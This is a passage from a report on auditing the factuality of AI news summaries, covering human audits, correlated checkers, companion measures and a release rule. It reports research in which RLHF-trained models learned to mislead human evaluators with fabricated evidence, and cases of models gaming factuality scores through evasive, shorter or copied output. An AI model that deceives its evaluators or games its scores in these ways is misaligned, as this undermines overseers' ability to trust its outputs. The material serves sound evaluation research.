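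Amatya and colleagues used a smaller audit to test VeriScore, which compares claims with web search results, on long answers rather than summaries. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 300 claims, 50 from each of six models, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. The sample contained roughly equal numbers of claims that VeriScore had accepted and rejected, with no more than one claim from any answer.

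The two annotators gave the same label to 78 per cent of the claims on which both made a judgement (kappa 0.50). Where they agreed, VeriScore matched them 84 per cent of the time. It was right about 97 per cent of the claims it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected, so it understated the models' accuracy. VeriScore accepted about 43 per cent of the claims in the untrained model's biographies, but if the audit's error rates applied to those biographies, the true figure would be about 62 per cent.

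The audit is useful evidence about VeriScore's overall bias, but it was too small to show whether VeriScore favoured one training method over another. A rate estimated from 50 claims has a margin of error of 10 points or more. A publisher auditing a release needs to use most of its labels on the two models it is comparing.

### When the model makes errors harder to see

An audit is misleading if people miss more of the new model's errors than of the old one's. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can cause this. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) rewards a model for output that people are likely to approve. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models, now outdated. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

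They hired 35 experienced readers for the questions and 10 programming students for the code. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and none saw the same question twice. They had three minutes per answer and ten per program. The share of wrong outputs they accepted rose sharply:

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after | Change in overall approval |
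|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

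If the old and new summarisers were both 90 per cent faithful, but annotators accepted 41 per cent of the old one's unfaithful summaries and 65 per cent of the new one's, the new one would appear 2.4 points more faithful. Blinding would not prevent this, because the difference is in the summaries themselves.

The risk for summaries is probably smaller, because a summary does not usually argue for its own accuracy and a reward from a factuality checker is not a prediction of human approval. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often. Time pressure probably contributed to people's mistakes in their study, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and the dataset's correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. An audit can reduce the risk by giving annotators enough time and requiring them to find the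 supporting passage themselves. It can also include summaries with known errors from each model, to test whether annotators miss more errors in the new model's summaries.

### A clinical audit, and when documents stop being held out

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, describe one of the largest manual audits of AI summaries. In 18 experiments, they generated clinical notes from the same 25 transcripts of primary-care consultations, mostly using GPT-4 with different prompts and workflows. This produced 450 notes with 12,999 sentences.

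The researchers recruited 50 doctors. Two of them checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, then went through the transcript for clinically relevant information that the note had left out. A senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled disagreements. The doctors classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment:

| | Sentences affected | Share of sentences checked | Major |
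|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 of 12,999 in the notes | 1.47% | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts | 3.45% | 286 (16.7%) |

Omissions were more common than hallucinations but much less likely to be major. Even so, counting only hallucinations would have missed more than three quarters of the major errors. The error rate also depends on whether the audit counts sentences or notes. Hallucinations appeared in 1.47 per cent of sentences, but notes averaged 29 sentences, so up to 42 per cent of notes could have contained one.

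The labels also showed that a seemingly sensible change increased major errors. In one experiment, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note. Major hallucinations rose to 25, compared with 4 for a structured prompt without this step, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47.

However, the researchers used the results of each experiment to plan the next. By the later rounds, the 25 transcripts had become a development set, scored by doctors instead of the automated checker. The biggest improvements are too large to be luck. In one series of prompts, for example, major omissions fell from 61 to none. But the fall in major hallucinations from 4 to 1 between two other prompts could easily be chance. Even with no major omissions in 25 notes, the true rate could still be about 11 per cent of notes. The researchers conclude that their best set-ups made fewer errors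 than earlier studies had reported for human-written notes. Testing that claim would require running the chosen set-ups on new transcripts and comparing the output with doctors' notes on the same consultations.

The publisher could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose it audits five equally good versions on the same 300 articles and releases the one that people rate highest. Because of the optimiser's curse, the highest-rated version would on average look up to 2 points better than it is. The set also stops being held out if an engineer rewrites the prompt to prevent errors that annotators found, or if the team rejects the winner and then tries the runner-up on the same articles.

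Once an audit has influenced a choice, its articles and labels belong in the development set, where they remain useful for finding errors and testing checkers. A news publisher can easily draw new articles for the next audit, but it has to pay for new labels each time, so it makes sense to save the audit for candidates that the team is ready to release. It also makes sense to set the rule for accepting or rejecting them before labelling starts.

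## Which other safeguards help, and where do they fail?

Human audits cost too much to repeat after every change of prompt, so a team also needs cheaper ways to notice during development when the factuality score rises but the summaries don't become more factual. Several exist, but most fail because they miss the same errors as the checker or because the team starts optimising for them too.

### A second checker kept out of selection

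When a team reranks outputs with a metric and then reports the same metric, the score comes out too high. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025), a paper on machine translation, calls this metric interference and cites earlier work in which the interference also weakened the metric's correlation with human judgement. Gehrmann similarly argues that reward models and evaluation metrics cannot replace each other. The usual remedy is to evaluate the selected model with a second checker that was not used in selection or training.

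How much the second checker reveals depends on how far its errors overlap with the first one's. In the earlier example with 20 candidates, the winner's lead included 2.5 points of true faithfulness and 2.5 points of checker bias. Suppose the second checker's bias varies just as much between candidates, and let $r$ be the correlation between the two biases. On new articles, the second checker will on average show a lead of

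$$\text{lead} = 2.5 + 2.5\,r$$

If the biases are unrelated, the second checker shows the true lead. At $r$ = 0.5 it shows a lead of 3.75 points, and at $r$ = 0.9 it shows 4.75, which seems to confirm the gain even though only half of it is real.

Metrics kept out of selection sometimes expose a misleading gain and sometimes miss it. When Chaudhury and colleagues reranked XSum summaries with FactCC, its score rose by 12 points while three other checkers hardly moved, a clear warning that the gain might not reflect better factuality. But *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024), which studied translation, found that metrics kept out of selection often scored the selected translations higher when human raters thought them worse.

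Switching to a judge model from another company may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked LLM judges to pick the better of two answers on general tasks. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Errors by leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time.

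A trained checker may be a better second check on an LLM judge. In Godbole and Jia's tests, GPT-4-turbo and a MiniCheck model were about equally accurate but often flagged different claims. A team can measure the overlap between its own two checkers on labelled summaries from an old audit. It also has to use the second checker sparingly, because if it rejects one winning model after another until both checkers approve, it is selecting on both.

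### Combining several checkers

A team could instead use all its checkers for selection and average their scores or take a majority vote. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they carry as much information as this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\rho}$$

Hossain and colleagues built a panel of ten judges by giving five open models two prompts each. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, which made the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

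Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine LLMs from seven model families on entailment. The panel was worth about two independent judges:

| Dataset | Majority vote of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9 per cent of the time. These results look worse than they are, because a team needs human labels to know which single judge is best, and because Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

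Combining checkers still helps a little. In the 20-candidate example, averaging three checkers with independent biases would raise the winner's true lead from 2.5 to 3.0 points. If their biases had a correlation of 0.5, the lead would rise to 2.7.

More elaborate voting rules may not improve on a simple majority. Hossain and colleagues tried two that give less credit to agreement between judges with shared weaknesses, and on eight datasets from LLM-AggreFact neither did better. They also found that a low correlation between votes can be falsely reassuring. In one experiment, they relabelled up to 20 per cent of the examples so that a group of judges with the same bias was wrong about them. The majority became less reliable, but the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the panel appeared to be worth 6.0 independent judges instead of 3.4.

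Training against a combination of metrics optimises for it more strongly than voting does. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) trained summarisers on XSum against groups of entailment-based reward models and found only small improvements over using one. Training for factuality made the summaries shorter and less specific, with fewer numbers. The paper's general explanation is that different reward models associate the same features with high quality, so a model trained against them can learn to score well on all of them at once.

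### Training only on pairs that the checkers rank alike

*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, by Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, uses agreement between checkers to filter the training data. The summariser writes two similarly worded summaries of each document, so that they differ mainly in their facts. Two checkers, SummaC and SBERTScore, then score both summaries. SBERTScore measures how close each summary sentence is in meaning to its nearest source sentence. The researchers discard the pairs where the checkers disagree about which summary is better, which were 27 to 37 per cent of the total. They then train the summariser to make the higher-scoring summary in each remaining pair more likely.

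Other automated measures judged the results. On XSum they were:

| Model | AlignScore, before | AlignScore, after | FactCC, before | FactCC, after | ChatGPT preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 86.6 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 51.4% |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 75.8 | 62.4 | 80.6 | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.1 | 88.7 | 75.1 | 77.4 | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 82.5 | 83.2 | 75.9 | 80.5 | 39.0% |

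Training on pairs that both checkers agreed on gave a higher AlignScore than using the better checker alone in 15 of 16 comparisons, which covered four models, two datasets and two ways of generating pairs. Some of these gains were only a fraction of a point. Discarding the disputed pairs helped less consistently, raising AlignScore in 11 of the 16 cases and lowering it in five.

No people judged the summaries, so the size of the real gain is unknown. AlignScore averages over sentences much as SummaC does and may share some of its biases. ChatGPT rated more of the summaries error-free after training, but in seven of eight comparisons it preferred the starting model's summaries overall, mostly citing their greater detail. Ye and colleagues conclude that their models leave out some details to reduce the risk of error.

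Filtering by agreement removes cases where only one checker is wrong. It keeps cases where both are wrong, which then make up a larger share of the errors in the training data.

### FACTS Grounding: several judges and a filter

Google's FACTS Grounding test combines a panel of judges with a filter for evasive answers. The current version, from December 2025, uses the same prompts as the first but has two new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Each judge passes an answer only if the document supports every claim in the answer, and a model's score is the average of the two pass rates after the filter.

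The designers use several judges because LLMs tend to favour their own output. For the first version, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that models rated their own answers 3.23 per cent higher on average. All the models ranked in that version came from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, and each company supplied one of the three judges, so this bias should have roughly cancelled out. The new panel has two judges, neither of them from Anthropic or xAI, whose models are also ranked. A bonus of the same size from one judge would add about 1.6 points to a model's score. That is enough to change the order of models with close scores, but much less than the 7 points between Claude 4.5 Opus and the nearest Google or OpenAI model above it.

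The new judges catch more errors than the old ones. Cheng and colleagues compared both sets with human labels on 320 answers, and their published rates imply these counts:

| Judge | Unfaithful answers caught, of 68 | Faithful answers wrongly rejected, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (old) | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (old) | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (new) | 33 | 42 |
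| GPT-5 (new) | 46 | 69 |

The prompt mattered as much as the model. With the old prompt, GPT-5 caught only 19 of the 68 unfaithful answers and wrongly rejected 18 faithful ones.

At the new judges' rates, a model whose answers are 90 per cent faithful would score about 74 before the filter, and one whose answers are 80 per cent faithful would score about 71. A true gap of 10 points therefore shrinks to less than 4, on a leaderboard where most scores have a margin of error of about 2 points.

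Cheng and colleagues warn that short, evasive answers can "hack" the score, which is why the filter is there. In one of their examples, the user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the answer is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this answer, but the answer gives no reasons, so it should fail the filter and count as inaccurate.

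In the first version, this filter lowered scores by 1 to 5 per cent and swapped the top two models, which were too close for the swap to mean much. It was also lenient, failing an answer only if all three judges rejected it. In a test on 450 answers, the judges individually missed 63, 74 and 81 per cent of the evasive ones. The filter could catch no more than the weakest judge did, so it caught at most about a fifth. These figures assume that evasive answers are the positive class in the published table, which fits how few answers the filter removed. The designers chose this rule to remove only the worst answers, so a moderately vague model would usually get through.

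### Measures reported beside the score

A team can also look for vagueness and other side effects by reporting what the factuality score leaves out. Suppose the publisher compares its current model with two candidates on the same articles (all figures are invented):

| Measure | Current model | Candidate X | Candidate Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries that pass the checker | 90% | 97% | 94% |
| Average length in words | 82 | 41 | 78 |
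| Words in long copied passages | 14% | 52% | 16% |
| Key points covered | 74% | 49% | 75% |
| Claims per summary | 7.1 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| Articles declined | 0.5% | 4.0% | 0.5% |

X has the highest score, but it makes fewer than half as many claims as the current model, so it has fewer chances to be wrong. If errors fall on claims at random, the checker flags about 1.5 per cent of the current model's claims, 1.0 per cent of X's and 0.9 per cent of Y's. At 7.1 claims per summary, X would score about 93 per cent, so more than half of its 7-point gain comes from making fewer claims. Some of the rest may come from copying. Y scores lower than X but has improved without giving anything up.

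A simple program can calculate most of these measures by counting words, figures and copied passages. Coverage is harder to measure, since someone has to decide what the key points are. In the FACTS test for questions about images, Cheng and colleagues had people list the essential facts for each question and an automated judge check which ones an answer included. The judge's coverage scores correlated with people's at 0.64. Scoring coverage separately from accuracy also showed differences in style between models. Gemini 3 Pro covered more of the essential facts than GPT-5.1 (68.4 against 58.3 per cent), but more of its answers contained a contradiction.

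Companion measures stop working if the team optimises for them one at a time. When Pham and colleagues penalised copying, their model declined most questions instead, and a model given a target number of claims can add filler. A change in a companion measure can also be legitimate, for instance if readers want shorter summaries. It makes sense to read some summaries after a large change before going further, and to leave each measure out of the training reward unless the team is also monitoring the others.

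### Stress tests on the winner's own summaries

A checker's published accuracy comes from other models' summaries, and it may be worse on the winner's. Ramprasad and Wallace's tests with corrected errors and harmless edits can be adapted to find out. The team would take summaries that people have already judged, from both the winner and the current model, and make three kinds of change:

- plant one error in each faithful summary, such as a wrong name, and count how often the checker catches it
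- correct the error in each unfaithful summary, and see whether the score rises
- reword faithful summaries or reorder their sentences without changing the meaning, and see whether the score stays the same

The most important comparison is between the checker's detection rates for the two models. If it catches 60 per cent of the errors planted in the current model's summaries but only 20 per cent of those planted in the winner's, the winner's style is making errors harder for the checker to detect, and the two models' scores are not comparable. With 100 planted errors per model, a difference of about 14 percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance.

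Tests that use planted errors can fail because those errors may be unlike real ones. A checker could catch every swapped name and still miss the selected model's usual mistake, such as joining two true statements so that they imply something false. Errors found in earlier audits are therefore better templates than invented ones. If an LLM makes the edits, a person also has to check them, because an edit meant to be harmless can introduce an error that the checker is right to penalise.

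### Limits on optimisation

Teams can also put less pressure on the score by trying fewer candidates. This makes the winner's score less inflated but also gives up real improvement, as the earlier comparison of 5, 20 and 100 candidates showed. The better reason to limit the pool is that a larger one is more likely to include a candidate that, like model B, is very good at getting high scores from the checker. If one candidate in 100 is like that, a pool of 5 has about a 5 per cent chance of containing one, and a pool of 100 has a 63 per cent chance. A log of every version tried, including discarded prompts, at least lets the team see how large its pool was. Ranking the finalists on new articles guards against overfitting to the development set through repeated use.

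The usual limits in training are early stopping and a drift penalty, like the one Roit and colleagues used. A drift penalty limits how far a model moves, but a small move in the wrong direction can still do a lot of damage. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, report a case where a drift penalty did not help, though in legal reasoning rather than summarisation. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that favoured citations, legal jargon and length but ignored whether the answer was right. Accuracy fell from 50.0 to 7.2 per cent, almost entirely because the model stopped giving an answer in the required form. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy had already dropped to 33.3 per cent after 45 of the 476 training steps, when the model had barely drifted by the usual measure.

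To decide when to stop, Sahoo and Shenk suggest two diagnostics. The first is a running correlation between the training reward (the proxy) and the true reward over the last 128 outputs. The second, the regret gap, compares how much the two have risen since training began:

$$\text{regret gap} = (P_t - P_0) - \alpha\,(Q_t - Q_0)$$

$P$ is the average proxy reward and $Q$ is the average true reward, where 0 marks the start and $t$ marks the present. The constant $\alpha$ puts the two on the same scale, and the researchers estimate it from the first tenth of training. For a summariser with both measured in percentage points, $\alpha$ might be 1. If the score has risen by 5 points and human-judged faithfulness by 4, the gap is 1. If the score is later 11 points above its starting value and faithfulness is only 2 points above its own, the gap is 9, and the team should go back to the earlier version.

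In the legal experiment, the correlation ended at −0.020 and the regret gap at 1.097, so about 1.1 units of proxy reward came with no matching gain in correctness. Neither figure is easy to interpret alone. The correlation was near zero for most of the run, so it was stronger evidence of a bad reward than of a turning point. In summarisation, it would also be low if nearly every summary were faithful, because faithfulness would vary little. If the two rewards are unrelated in the early phase, $\alpha$ is close to zero and the regret gap just measures the rise in the proxy.

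Both diagnostics need a trusted measure of the truth. The legal questions came with an answer key, but summaries don't, so people would have to label a batch of them at each check. Replacing those labels with an automatic measure can make the check unreliable. Sahoo and Shenk also tried a score for how lawyerly an answer looked. It depended mostly on length, which the reward also favoured, so it rose to near its maximum and stopped being informative. Their evidence comes from a single training run, and part of the collapse may have occurred because answers were limited to 256 tokens and longer ones were cut off before the final line.

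### Retraining the checker on its failures

When an audit finds errors that the checker missed, the team can add them to the checker's training data. This can help a lot if the checker had a specific blind spot, and it may not take many labels. *AutoMetrics* (2025), which presents a method for fitting metrics to human ratings on subjective tasks, reports moderate correlation with human ratings using about 80 labelled examples. It also warns against supplementing a few examples with large amounts of synthetic data, because the metric may then learn quirks of the dataset instead of quality. Experts still had to remove measures that matched the human ratings only by chance.

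The team also has to keep retraining the checker, because each selection favours models whose errors the current version misses. The earlier checker caught 80 per cent of summaries with wrong figures but only 20 per cent of those that confused who did what. If retraining raised the second rate to 70 per cent, two models that were each unfaithful 10 per cent of the time, one through each kind of error, would have 8 and 7 per cent of their summaries flagged, which is nearly fair. But if the new checker still caught only 20 per cent of misattributed quotations, a third model with the same error rate that made mostly that mistake would have about 2 per cent flagged and would win the next selection.

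After each round of retraining the checker, the team needs to audit the new top-scoring model. The team should also keep all past failures as a test set, in case the retrained checker no longer catches old errors. Scores from before and after retraining are not comparable, so the team has to score the old models again.

### A sample release rule

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a paper on evaluating search systems, recommends combining several complementary metrics with human labels to guard against models overfitted to one LLM judge. The proposed rule below applies that advice to the news publisher, using illustrative thresholds.

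1. Before comparing candidates, the team writes down how many versions it will try and which checker will choose between them. It reserves a second checker of a different kind and a set of new articles.
2. The highest scorer goes forward only if it covers at least as many key points as the current model, within 2 points, and declines no more articles. If its length, copying or number of claims has changed by more than a fifth, someone reads 30 summaries and decides whether the change is acceptable.
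3. The team runs the reserved checker once, on the new articles. If it shows less than half of the first checker's gain, the team stops treating the score as evidence of improvement.
4. The team plants 100 errors in each model's summaries. If the checker catches clearly fewer of the winner's, the team again disregards the score gain.
5. People then audit both models on the same new articles. The winner replaces the current model only if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in faithfulness lies entirely above −2 points and serious errors have not become more common.
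6. The team reports the human-judged rate, whatever the checker's score was. It claims an improvement in faithfulness only if the whole interval is above zero.

Steps 3 and 4 do not reject a candidate by themselves, because a model with an inflated score may still be better. They show the team that the decision depends on the audit. If the new model is really 2 points more faithful and the two models differ on 10 per cent of articles, a sample of about 490 articles gives it an 80 per cent chance of passing step 5. If it is no better than the current model, it will usually fail, and the publisher will have little reason to switch.

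Under this rule, candidate X would fail at step 2 because it covers only 49 per cent of the key points, so the publisher would not have to pay for an audit of it. Candidate Y, which scores 3 points lower than X, would go on to the later steps.
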